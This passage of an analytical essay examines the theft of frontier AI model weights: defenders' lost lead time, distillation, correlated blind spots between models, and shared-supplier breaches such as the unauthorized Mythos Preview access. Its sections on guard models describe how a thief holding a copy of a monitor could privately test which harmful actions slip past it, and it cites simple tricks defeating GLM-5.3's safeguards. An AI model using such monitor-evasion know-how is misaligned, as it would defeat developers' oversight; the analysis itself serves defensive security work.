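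| On release day | 3 | 6.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 2 months after release | 1 | 4.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 5 months after release | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The cybersecurity columns are more relevant here because a thief who wants to break into systems cares about hacking ability. The worst case is the theft of an unreleased model. Developers use such models internally for some time before selling them, so the weights are most valuable when few outsiders know the model exists.

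Discovering the theft late leaves the developer less time to respond, though it doesn't change the total loss. If a thief had the model running on release day and the developer noticed four months later, only two and a half of the six and a half months would remain. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, so that would be enough time to fix the worst flaws but few others.

Suppose someone had stolen Mythos Preview on April 7, when Anthropic announced it, and needed a month to get it running. GLM-5.3 came out in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model that, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks on its own. By that standard, the theft would have shortened defenders' head start by three to four months. But if GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the leading models when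 it came out, it matched models from the start of the year, which were weaker than Mythos Preview, and defenders would have lost more time.

In the six and a half months before an equally capable open-weight model arrived, open-source maintainers fixing 70 flaws a month would patch about 450 of the 4,458 still open on Anthropic's count. About 90% would remain open even without a theft, so slow patching may do more harm to open-source software than the theft itself. The outlook is better if maintainers fix the most dangerous flaws first, and the comparison doesn't apply to companies that patch their own code quickly.

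These figures could overstate the loss if the thief is a powerful state. The state's developers may have unreleased models that are better than their public ones, which would shorten L for that state. The formula also treats all lost months as equally harmful, although a thief with the model running in the first weeks would find far more unfixed flaws than one who started just before the open-weight model arrived.

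### Distillation as another way to lose the lead

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, shortens L without any theft. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities are the same ones* reports that Anthropic traced about 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese labs MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic said that distillation can't give China models equal to the best American ones but can bring it within a few months of them.

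If distillation cut the cyber lag from 6.5 months to four, defenders would lose four months to a theft on release day instead of 6.5. The theft would look less serious only because they had already lost the other 2.5 months to distillation. Distillation would also help many more attackers than the theft if the copier published its weights and the thief kept the stolen model private. Nobody has measured how much of the drop in the lag is due to distillation. Chinese labs have strong researchers of their own, and AISI's measurements don't separate the causes.

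A theft would also make distillation much easier. The thief could ask the stolen copy as many questions as its own hardware allowed and read the model's full reasoning, which Anthropic hides from customers. A state could pass the resulting transcripts to its own developers without handing over the stolen file. Those developers' next models would improve, which would shrink the lag for every attacker who could use them.

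### The EU's exemption for weaker models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 rests on similar reasoning. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to protect their most capable models against theft, but the code exempts any model less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. Stealing an exempt model gives a thief no new ability, which is the case in the formula where L − a has reached zero.

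The exemption makes sense, but its effect depends on which capabilities regulators compare. Open-weight models are about three months behind overall and six to seven months behind in hacking. If regulators went by overall scores, a model could lose its protection while still better at hacking than any model an attacker could download. Comparing only hacking skills would avoid this problem.

Even a weaker model can be worth stealing for other reasons. Its weights might contain trade secrets from internal documents. If the developer still uses the model to monitor its systems, a thief could practice evading the monitor in private. A developer would be wise to guard such a model whether or not the code requires it.

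### A contest between equal models

During the lost months, attacker and defender have the same model. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) describes a contest held under roughly these conditions. In each of 23 matches, two teams of AI agents received identical vulnerable Linux machines. One agent on each team attacked the opponent's machine while another defended the team's own. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

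The defending agents patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while the attacking agents broke in 28.3% of the time, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). But a defender also has to keep its services running. Only 23.9% of the defending agents patched a flaw and kept everything available throughout the match, and 15.2% did both without an intrusion. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

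The defending agents had a large advantage because they held administrator passwords for their own machines, while the attackers had only a network address. A developer would have the same kind of advantage over a thief outside its network. The contest suggests that an attacker with an equal model doesn't automatically have the advantage, and that a defender can waste its own with hasty repairs. More than half of the teams that patched a flaw lost some service, though the patch wasn't always the reason.

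The contest is weak evidence about what would happen after a real theft. With 46 team results, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that attack and defense were equally easy. Patching one flaw is also a weak measure of successful defense, since the attacker may use another. In the most common result, neither team captured anything and both kept their services running, which probably reflects the limits of a 2025 model working for 15 minutes. The balance between attack and defense could be very different for stronger models with weeks to work.

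### Organizations that patch slowly

Having a model as capable as the attacker's helps defenders only if they fix the flaws they find. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) focus on what they call trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and only 40% used two-factor authentication.

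According to Murphy and Stone, many such firms have escaped attack because skilled attackers are scarce and prefer richer targets. Because AI lowers the cost of each attack, more of these firms become worth attacking. AI also lets attackers build exploits sooner, so a slow firm would still be too slow even if it caught up with today's best defenders.

For these firms, it makes little difference whether the software vendor has the same model as the thief. The vendor can find a flaw and publish a patch the same day, but a firm that takes a month to install it stays exposed for that month. GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to turn Firefox's fixes into an attack, so even a policy of installing patches within two weeks leaves a long gap. Automatic updates would help these firms more than a better model.

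The danger also depends on who has the stolen copy. A state with limited computing power would probably use the copy against valuable targets, so the theft might never affect a small manufacturer. A criminal group would have more reason to attack many poorly defended firms, and the copy would give it the capacity to do so.

### What to do after a theft

A developer that discovers a theft can scan its code for flaws again with as much computing power as it can spare. It also has to decide whether to give the model to many more defenders or keep it restricted.

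Rescanning makes most sense for the developer's own systems, because its engineers can fix the flaws they find there and the thief probably lacks the source code. If the developer made ten times as many passes as the thief, the thief would find few flaws that the developer had missed. But against a state with a data center like Horinger, that many passes would take so much computing power that work on the next model would slow down.

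Scanning open-source software again would achieve much less. Anthropic added 11,813 possible flaws in the eight weeks to November 2, and maintainers were already far behind. The developer would do better to confirm the most serious flaws already on the list and write patches for them.

Wider access to the model would let more people work on those repairs. The thief already has the model, so withholding it from banks, hospitals and software companies wouldn't protect them from that thief. Companies with access could scan and fix their own code, as Claude Security's customers did. For open-source projects, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free periodic scans with its strongest models. A developer could expand a service like this without giving maintainers direct access to the model.

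The main drawback of wider access is that more attackers may get in too. In May, Google confirmed that a criminal had used a frontier model to find a way around two-factor authentication, build an exploit and use it before defenders knew of the flaw. More customers also mean more chances for distillation. According to The Next Web, the United States must either restrict access and keep defensive tools from allies, or widen it and help attackers.

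Hosted access is much safer than publishing the weights, because the developer keeps its filters and can close accounts. Fasano and colleagues report that in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never got past those of the protected Claude models. Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, but the direction of the result is plausible. Strict filters would block some honest defenders, as they did at Hugging Face, so a developer would need to verify these users and relax the filters for them.

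Restricting access to the hosted model is most defensible when a single state has stolen the weights and is likely to keep them private. Other attackers would still be months behind, and the restriction would preserve that delay, but it would also leave many defenders with weaker tools than the thief has. If the thief published or sold the weights, other attackers could get them too, and the restriction would mainly hurt defenders.

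Some commentators think wider access is less dangerous than developers suggest. In early October, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that an accidental release of Mythos's weights would have caused more attacks but no disaster. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisited that claim after a wave of critical flaws that people called "Black October", and largely stood by it, though nervously. The question is still open because GLM-5.3 had been available for only about two months by then, and evidence of attacks often appears late. A Lawfare commentary concludes that keeping dangerous models from attackers is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on securing their own and companies' systems.

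The developer's best response is probably to rescan its own systems immediately and offer filtered, hosted access to the model to defenders who can fix their own code. Both steps would reduce the number of unfixed flaws without giving every attacker an unrestricted copy. Publishing the weights would be hard to justify while the thief was keeping them private. If the developer learned of the theft only after an equally capable open-weight model had come out, restricting access would no longer give defenders extra time.

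## Whether defenses built on the stolen model share its blind spots

A developer that rescans its code after a theft will still miss any flaw its model can't recognize. A thief who relies on the stolen copy will miss the same flaw, so at first the theft doesn't make it more dangerous. The flaw becomes more dangerous if the thief adds something the developer hasn't tried, such as a skilled person, a specialized tool or a second model. A scan can miss many flaws. Mythos Preview's first scan of curl, for example, probably missed dozens.

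Developers also use models as guards, for instance to review code changes or watch AI agents' logs for suspicious behavior. A blind spot in a guard is more serious because anything harmful that the guard misjudges gets through unless another barrier stops it. A thief with a copy of the guard can also look for its mistakes in private, whereas testing the developer's own guard leaves failed attempts in the logs.

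Both dangers depend partly on how often two models, or two copies of one model, make the same mistake. Engineers studied a version of this question in the 1980s.

### Why separate systems miss the same things

Engineers sometimes use N-version programming for critical software such as flight controls. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and goes with the majority answer. If the versions' errors were unrelated, two programs that each failed on one input in a thousand would fail together on only one in a million.

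Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is usually too optimistic. Some inputs are harder than others, and separate teams tend to fail on the hard ones. The same reasoning works for flaws in code. Let m be the chance that a system misses a particular flaw. If two similar systems search separately, the chance that both miss that flaw is m². Averaged over all flaws, this gives

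P(both miss) = m̄² + Var(m)

where m̄ is the average miss rate and Var(m) measures how much the miss rate varies between flaws. Unrelated errors would give only m̄². A variance can't be negative, so shared misses are at least as common as independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee proved that errors are independent only if every input is equally hard, apart from inputs that practically never occur.

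Suppose two systems, neither copied from the other and with no communication between them, each have a 10% chance of missing any flaw in the easier half and a 70% chance of missing any flaw in the harder half. Each misses 40% of flaws on average, so if their errors were unrelated, both would miss 16% of the flaws. Instead, both miss 1% of the easier half and 49% of the harder half, which averages 25%. The extra nine percentage points equal the variance in miss rate across flaws.

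The earlier formula for flaws that only the attacker finds subtracts this same variance. When the variance is large, the thief therefore has fewer flaws to exploit right after the theft, but anyone using a different method has more.

The error in assuming that systems miss flaws independently grows with the number of systems. If ten systems like these were independent, about 0.01% of the flaws would get past all ten. The real figure is 1.4%, more than 100 times as high.

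Majority voting can even make detection worse. If three of these systems scan the code and the developer accepts a flaw only when at least two report it, the developer misses 40.6% of the flaws, slightly more than with one system. If the systems' errors were independent, it would miss 35.2%. Voting helps with the easy flaws, but the majority usually misses the hard ones. If the developer instead follows up every flaw that any of the three reports, it misses only 17% but gets more false alarms.

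Adding copies of the same system helps least. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that identical copies of an ordinary program give no guarantee against design faults, because an input that triggers a fault makes every copy fail. Language models differ slightly, since a second run sometimes catches what the first missed, but more copies won't find a flaw that the model misses every time.

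### Twenty-seven students and 48 AI programs

In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

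In one million further tests, six of the programs never failed and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of those tests, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, at their observed rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults in the preliminary analysis all occurred in programs from both universities. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. Even the program by the student with the most experience of such systems shared several faults with other programs.

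Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. A million tests produced 429 shared failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The ratio of observed to expected shared failures was lower than for the students' programs, but the two ratios aren't strictly comparable because the programs' individual failure rates differed.

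Ron and colleagues also found that redundancy helped even though the errors were correlated. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three that voted failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. Voting worked here because most programs got most inputs right, so a majority was wrong on few inputs.

The two teams disagree about what caused the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults they found resulted from an unclear specification. Ron and colleagues, using the same specification, traced most of the agents' errors to parts of it that were hard or ambiguous. If Ron and colleagues are right, clearer instructions would prevent some shared errors that switching models would not.

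Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much using different models helps, based on twelve models' solutions to 224 programming-contest problems. When five programs voted, the share of problems they solved completely rose from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible gain. Using a different programming language or prompt mattered much less than using a different model.

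The researchers left out problems that nearly all models solved or nearly all failed. This probably removed some of the variation in difficulty that makes models' errors coincide, so their errors could overlap more in ordinary work.

### Eleven flaws that ten models missed

Those experiments tested how well models write programs. HoF-Bench, the set of 95 CVEs from AISLE, is closer to a developer's situation because the models had to find flaws. When the models got a short briefing on each piece of code, the best of the ten missed 32% of the CVEs in four passes and the worst missed 60%. If their errors were independent, the expected number missed by all ten would be

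95 × m₁ × m₂ × … × m₁₀ ≈ 0.03

Under independence, there should almost certainly have been none, but Simecek and colleagues found 11. Independence fails just as badly for easy flaws, where it predicts that about 0.2 CVEs would be found by all ten models. The actual number was 21.

Differences in difficulty between programming languages explain roughly one of the 11 shared misses. Nine of the 11 were in C code, where the median model missed 69% of the flaws, against 19% in JavaScript. If each of the ten models independently missed 69% of the 45 flaws in C, they would have about one miss in common.

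Some C flaws are also harder to detect than others, for example those in larger files. If these models could detect almost none of about a fifth of the C flaws, and the rest were of ordinary difficulty, we would expect about nine shared misses. Difficulty can therefore explain the whole result, but only if we assume a group of flaws that none of these models can detect, which amounts to a shared blind spot.

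Part of the blind spot probably came from the harness, which was the same for all ten models. Without the briefing, all ten models missed the same 16 flaws. Simecek and colleagues suggest that in C, the evidence for a flaw often lies outside the files the model was reading. A thief with the same model and a better harness might therefore find some flaws that the developer's model seems unable to detect.

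Ten of the 95 CVEs were missed by every model, both with and without the briefing. AI can still find these flaws, since AISLE's own system had done so. The ten models in the test were also small or cheap, so the result doesn't show which flaws a leading developer's best model would miss.

### Models from different companies

A developer might hope to avoid shared errors by buying a second model from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models really are. They took two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions and looked at the questions that a pair of models both got wrong. They then counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer:

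| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, but only by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on HuggingFace. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if different companies had built them. This is discouraging for a developer with one of the best models, because the models good enough to check its work may also be the ones most likely to share its errors.

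These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two unrelated models could easily choose the same one. The answer key can also contain mistakes. When the key is wrong, good models give the correct answer and are marked as sharing an error. As models improve, such cases would make up more of their remaining "errors".

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allowed for the fact that accurate models agree more often simply because both are right. Their measure of similarity is

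κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. A κ of zero means the models agree no more than that, and a κ of one means they always agree. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

The researchers then had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. The more similar a model was to its judge, the better its grade, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this came from accuracy, since good models resemble good judges and also deserve high grades. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice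 version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

If guards behave like these judges, a guard might be too lenient toward code or actions from a stolen copy of itself. But grading exam answers is quite different from spotting an attack, and the models in the study are now old.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) showed that such estimates depend heavily on the baseline. (Garg also co-wrote *Correlated Errors*.) The earlier studies compared models with what independent models of the same accuracy would do if every question were equally hard. When Jo and colleagues gave each question its own difficulty, much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

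A low correlation between models' errors doesn't prove the models are different, because nobody knows how hard each question is. Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. When the analysis included only OpenAI's models, their errors hardly seemed correlated, although the models probably have much in common. As the researchers added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. Shared errors are therefore hardest to detect when all the available models are alike.

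The choice of baseline affects what a developer should do about the flaws that two models both miss, though it doesn't change how many there are. If two models miss a flaw because of similar training, a model with different training might catch it. If the flaw is hard for every model, the developer needs a different method, such as review by a human expert or a mathematical proof.

### When the thief has a copy of the guard

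Developers usually judge a monitor by its average error rate, which becomes much less informative once someone has stolen its weights. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions. An attacker without a copy has about a 1% chance of getting any one action past it, and each failed attempt sets off an alarm. With a copy, the attacker can test actions on private hardware without setting off an alarm, then use only those the copy lets through.

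Eckhardt and Lee's result gives the chance that the developer's guard will repeat a mistake that the copy has made:

P(guard misses | copy missed) = m̄ + Var(m) / m̄

If the guard had a 1% chance of missing each harmful action, its copy's mistakes would be random, and the guard would repeat only 1% of them. If the chance were instead 0.1% for 99% of harmful actions and 91% for the other 1%, the average miss rate would still be about 1%, but the guard would repeat about 82% of the copy's mistakes. So two guards with the same average miss rate can differ greatly in how well they would work after a theft.

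These numbers are invented, and they assume that the guard and the stolen copy receive the same input. In practice, the weights are only part of a guard. The thief may not know its instructions, which records it reads, what other checks surround it or when a person takes a closer look. But a thief who has been inside the developer's network might have learned some of this too.

The stolen model might also not be the one used for defense, since a monitor can run on different weights from the agents it watches, as Anthropic's log monitors did in April. But two models from one company probably share some errors, so studying one could still reveal something about the other, though none of the studies above measured how much.

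A developer whose guard has been stolen can train a new one. The new guard would probably share some of the old one's mistakes, since the same company would train it, perhaps on much of the same data, but the thief could no longer check which ones. The developer can also stop relying on the guard's judgment alone, for example by giving agents access to fewer systems, so that a wrong decision does less damage.

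### Models that check their own work

Many harnesses have a model review its own findings before anyone else sees them, to filter out false alarms. In the harness study, the models explicitly rejected 1,232 of their own reports. Galea Curmi and Wilde reviewed these again and found that 680 (55%) were real, 541 were false and 11 were uncertain.

The loss was smaller than this suggests, because many of the rejected reports were duplicates of flaws that the model had reported elsewhere in the same scan. With duplicates removed, the models kept 3,979 real findings and lost 455, or about one in ten. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for removing hundreds of false alarms. After a theft, however, a developer would benefit from rechecking the rejected reports, since a thief can test them instead of relying on the model's classification.

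More rounds of review don't necessarily help much. In HoF-Bench, replacing a single review with three reviews and a final arbiter raised the number of successful rediscoveries only from 974 to 1,007. Neither study compared self-review with review by a different but equally good model, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes came from shared blind spots.

The problem may be worse when a model reviews code it also wrote. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six models generate 1,050 programs, mostly web applications, and ran two automatic scanners on them. Each model tended to repeat its own security flaws. The models scored between 31% and 51% on a scale where 100% means that a feature, such as registering an account, always comes with the same flaws.

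Rewording the request removed many of the flaws but not all. Persistence scores across rewordings ranged from 12% for Grok to 36% for Composer. For all six models, flaws also carried over from one type of application to another. Kordonsky and colleagues conclude that many of the flaws come from a model's general coding habits and have little to do with the particular request.

In a manual check, 82% of one scanner's findings and 74% of the other's were genuine. The study didn't test whether a model reviewing the code recognizes its own habitual flaws. It may well do so, since finding mistakes in code is a different task from writing it.

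Keeping code private still gives the developer less of an advantage after a theft if the stolen model wrote much of that code, because the thief can use the model to learn which flaws the code is likely to contain. In the study, flaw patterns differed between models, so knowing one model's patterns was noticeably less useful for predicting another's. A developer could reduce this risk by testing for the flaws its model tends to repeat and by having a different model or a person write the most sensitive parts.

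### A second model

Adding a model from another family is the simplest remedy, and the evidence suggests that it helps somewhat. For two different systems, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = m̄₁ × m̄₂ + Cov(m₁, m₂)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if both systems tend to miss the same flaws and negative if each tends to catch the flaws the other misses. Suppose the first system has the miss rates used earlier, 10% for half of the flaws and 70% for the other half. If the second has the same rates with the halves swapped, both miss 7% of the flaws. With the same average miss rate, both would miss 16% if their misses were unrelated, and 25% if their rates matched on each half. So a weaker second system can be more useful than a better one if its weaknesses differ from the first system's.

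Real models rarely complement each other so well. The voting results from Nogueira and colleagues suggest that mixing models gives less than half the benefit it would if their errors were independent.

A second model is more valuable as a guard than the stolen one, because the thief may have no copy of it to study. This advantage disappears if the second model is open-weight, since the thief can download it. It shrinks if the thief can buy access to the model from its provider, although the provider might notice suspicious use. The developer could fine-tune an open-weight model on its own data and keep the result private, but the thief could probably still find many of the guard's weaknesses by studying the original.

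Keeping systems separate also has drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used different versions of flight software in its A320 family, but Boeing decided against this for the 777. Boeing thought it would restrict the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. An AI developer faces a milder version of this problem, because two guards from different model families need separate testing and produce separate alerts, and someone has to decide what to do when they disagree.

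### Scanners that follow fixed rules

A deterministic scanner checks code against fixed rules, so the same code always gets the same result. It has no model weights to steal, and its blind spots come from its rules. Snyk's comparison of its own scanner with five configurations of Claude shows how differently the two approaches can fail.

All five configurations found every instance of several well-known flaws, such as passwords written into the code and input that the server runs as a command. They did much worse on others, such as missing limits on resource use, which can let an attacker overload a server. They found between 8% and 48% of the cases the scanner flagged. They also tended to report one example of a repeated mistake and miss the rest. Tal and colleagues report that the configuration that did best on the largest application missed every unsafe file path the scanner had flagged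 there, in all five scans.

The models also found at least one probably real flaw that the scanner had missed, so a developer should use both. But many scanners are on the market, and a thief can often run the same ones. A scanner therefore gives the developer an advantage only if the developer runs it first.

Fixed rules may be more useful for limiting what a guard model has to decide. For example, a thief who has studied Anthropic's code reviewer for months can't use its mistakes to get a forbidden network connection past the company's automatic tests. The thief would have to find a flaw in the tests or change the rules, and changing the rules requires access to the company's systems.

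### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification avoids the model's blind spots most completely. An engineer or a model first states exactly what a program must never do, such as read memory that doesn't belong to it. Someone then writes a mathematical proof that the code never does this, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. The proof can come from a mathematician or from a language model that makes mistakes, because the checker rejects any proof with a faulty step.

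Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude found bugs and had to patch them first.

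If such a proof shows that no input can make a library read the wrong memory, then no stolen copy, stronger model or human expert can find one. How much each side searches also doesn't matter for the property the proof covers.

However, the guarantee covers only what was proved, under the proof's assumptions. One of the proofs shows that programs using a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error. But it applies only to single-threaded test programs, which do one thing at a time, and to inputs up to a set size. A thief could try larger inputs or look for a different kind of flaw, such as a missing permission check. The developer also needs to update the proof when the code changes.

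The model's blind spots can return in the statement being proved. If Claude decides what a library should guarantee and overlooks something, the checker will accept a valid proof of an incomplete property. Similarly, Ron and colleagues found that many errors began with an ambiguous specification. Statements are usually much shorter than the code they describe, so people can review them more thoroughly. A developer could also have a second model look for omissions.

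Proofs are also of little use for guards. An engineer can define a memory error exactly, but nobody has done the same for a suspicious code change or a harmful action, so there is nothing precise to prove about a model that has to recognize one.

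## What one developer's loss does to the security of the others

A theft also weakens the security of developers whose weights were not stolen. They run much of the same software as the victim and buy services from the same suppliers, and some defend their systems with weaker models than the one the thief now has. Each developer's security therefore depends partly on how well the others guard their weights.

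The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal called this kind of problem interdependent security in a 2003 paper of that name. In their main example, an airline can inspect every bag its own passengers check in and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from a less careful airline. Stolen weights can spread harm more widely than a transferred bag, because the thief can use the model against any developer, including ones that never dealt with the victim.

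### Shared software and a stronger attacker

Developers' servers mostly run on Linux, and their staff use the same few browsers, cloud services and open-source libraries. If a thief uses the stolen copy to find a flaw in one of these, the thief can exploit it against every developer that hasn't installed a fix. Maintainers still haven't patched most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported, so a thief with an Anthropic model would have many to rediscover. Anthropic could protect its own systems against these flaws, but other developers couldn't unless someone told them what the flaws were.

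In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. According to the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), the attack affected more than 2,500 organizations and 434,000 software pipelines, and exposed passwords and keys. An AI wrote the OECD's summary, so the exact counts may be unreliable. A stolen frontier model would help an attacker find other shared libraries to attack this way.

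Developers share hardware too. Many train on Nvidia chips in data centers owned by a few large cloud companies. Google, for example, develops its own Gemini models and supplies Anthropic with computing power. A flaw in the software that keeps cloud customers' data separate could expose the weights of several developers at once.

A rival with a weaker model can end up worse off than the company that lost its weights. In the earlier example with four passes each, the victim's model found a flaw in 10% of passes and the attacker's own model found it in 2%. Suppose a rival's model finds it in 5%. The two-searcher formula then gives these chances that the attacker finds the flaw and the defender misses it:

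| Defender | Before the theft | After the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 5.1% | 22.6% |
| Rival with a weaker model | 6.3% | 28.0% |

The rival would need about eight passes to bring its risk down to the victim's. Extra passes wouldn't help with flaws that its model can't find at all. The rival could try to buy access to the victim's model, but safety filters might block the work, as happened at Hugging Face.

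Gaps between developers can be large, but they don't last long. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview was well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at building exploits in CAISI's tests. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview then, OpenAI would have faced an attacker with a better exploit writer than its own. By September, OpenAI had a much stronger model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates it as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A theft of Astra could have put other developers at a similar disadvantage.

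Smaller developers therefore depend more on the leaders' security than the leaders depend on theirs. Still, the leaders have some reason to worry about thefts from other developers, because two models of similar strength often find different flaws.

A theft from one developer could also lower another's RAND security level, even if its defenses stayed the same, because each level depends on which attackers a developer can stop. A company that could keep out ordinary criminal groups might fail if those groups had a stolen frontier model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly ties security to attackers' abilities. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends enough security to stop the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime. When one of those attackers steals a developer's model, every other developer needs better security to meet the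 same standard.

### A breach at a shared supplier

Competing developers often buy from the same supplier. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it, TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports. The breach may have exposed how Mercor's customers train their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

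Information from the Mercor breach reportedly then helped outsiders reach Mythos Preview. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model. They gained access on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group combined that person's credentials with details from the Mercor breach to locate the model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that they guessed its web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. The group's members said they were motivated by curiosity, and they reportedly didn't use the model for hacking.

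The group had access to the model but never had its weights, so Anthropic could still cut it off.

Anthropic's August risk report describes what is probably the same incident, though some details differ. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarizes the company's version:

| | Press accounts in April | Anthropic's risk report |
|---|---|---|
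| Who | A private forum group, including an employee of a contractor that evaluates models | A few contractors at data-labeling vendors |
| How | The employee's credentials and a guess at the model's location | A flaw that let them obtain an API key |
| How long | Mythos Preview from April 7 until at least about April 21 | Several weeks in all, roughly two of them with Mythos Preview |
| How it ended | The group still had access when Bloomberg reported | Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it from an outside tip |

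The dates fit well, since April 7 to April 21 is two weeks. The accounts of how the incident ended are also compatible if the outside tip was Bloomberg's request for comment, or came at about the same time. An API key is a credential, and one vendor could both label data and evaluate models. But neither account mentions the other, so there may have been two incidents. Two incidents would reflect worse on Anthropic's suppliers, because outsiders or contractors would have misused access to the company's most restricted model twice in one month. In either case, Anthropic says nobody took weights, reached customer data or broke into its core networks.

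In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, said a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the companies with access could probably use the model. Many more people had access to Anthropic's other models through its vendors. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people used Anthropic's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and outside vendors were responsible for vetting them. Anthropic acknowledged that before April an attacker could probably have got a job at one of those vendors. If a vendor works for several developers, one such job could give an attacker a way into all of them.

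A shared supplier makes developers more likely to lose their weights in the same year, even if no theft causes another. As an invented example, suppose each developer has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a year, and one percentage point of that comes from a supplier whose failure would expose all of them. If one developer loses its weights, any other developer then has about a 23% chance of losing its own that year, compared with 5% if their risks were independent. A supplier like Mercor is less dangerous in this way because it handles training data and doesn't need the weights. A breach at a cloud company that stores weights for several developers would be much more serious.

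### Whether rivals would relax their own rules

After a theft, a rival might weaken its own safeguards on the grounds that a dangerous model is already outside its developer's control. Each large developer has a safety framework, its own set of rules for when a model needs more protection. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's specifies what to do if someone steals a rival's model, so each company's response would depend on how it interprets more general clauses.

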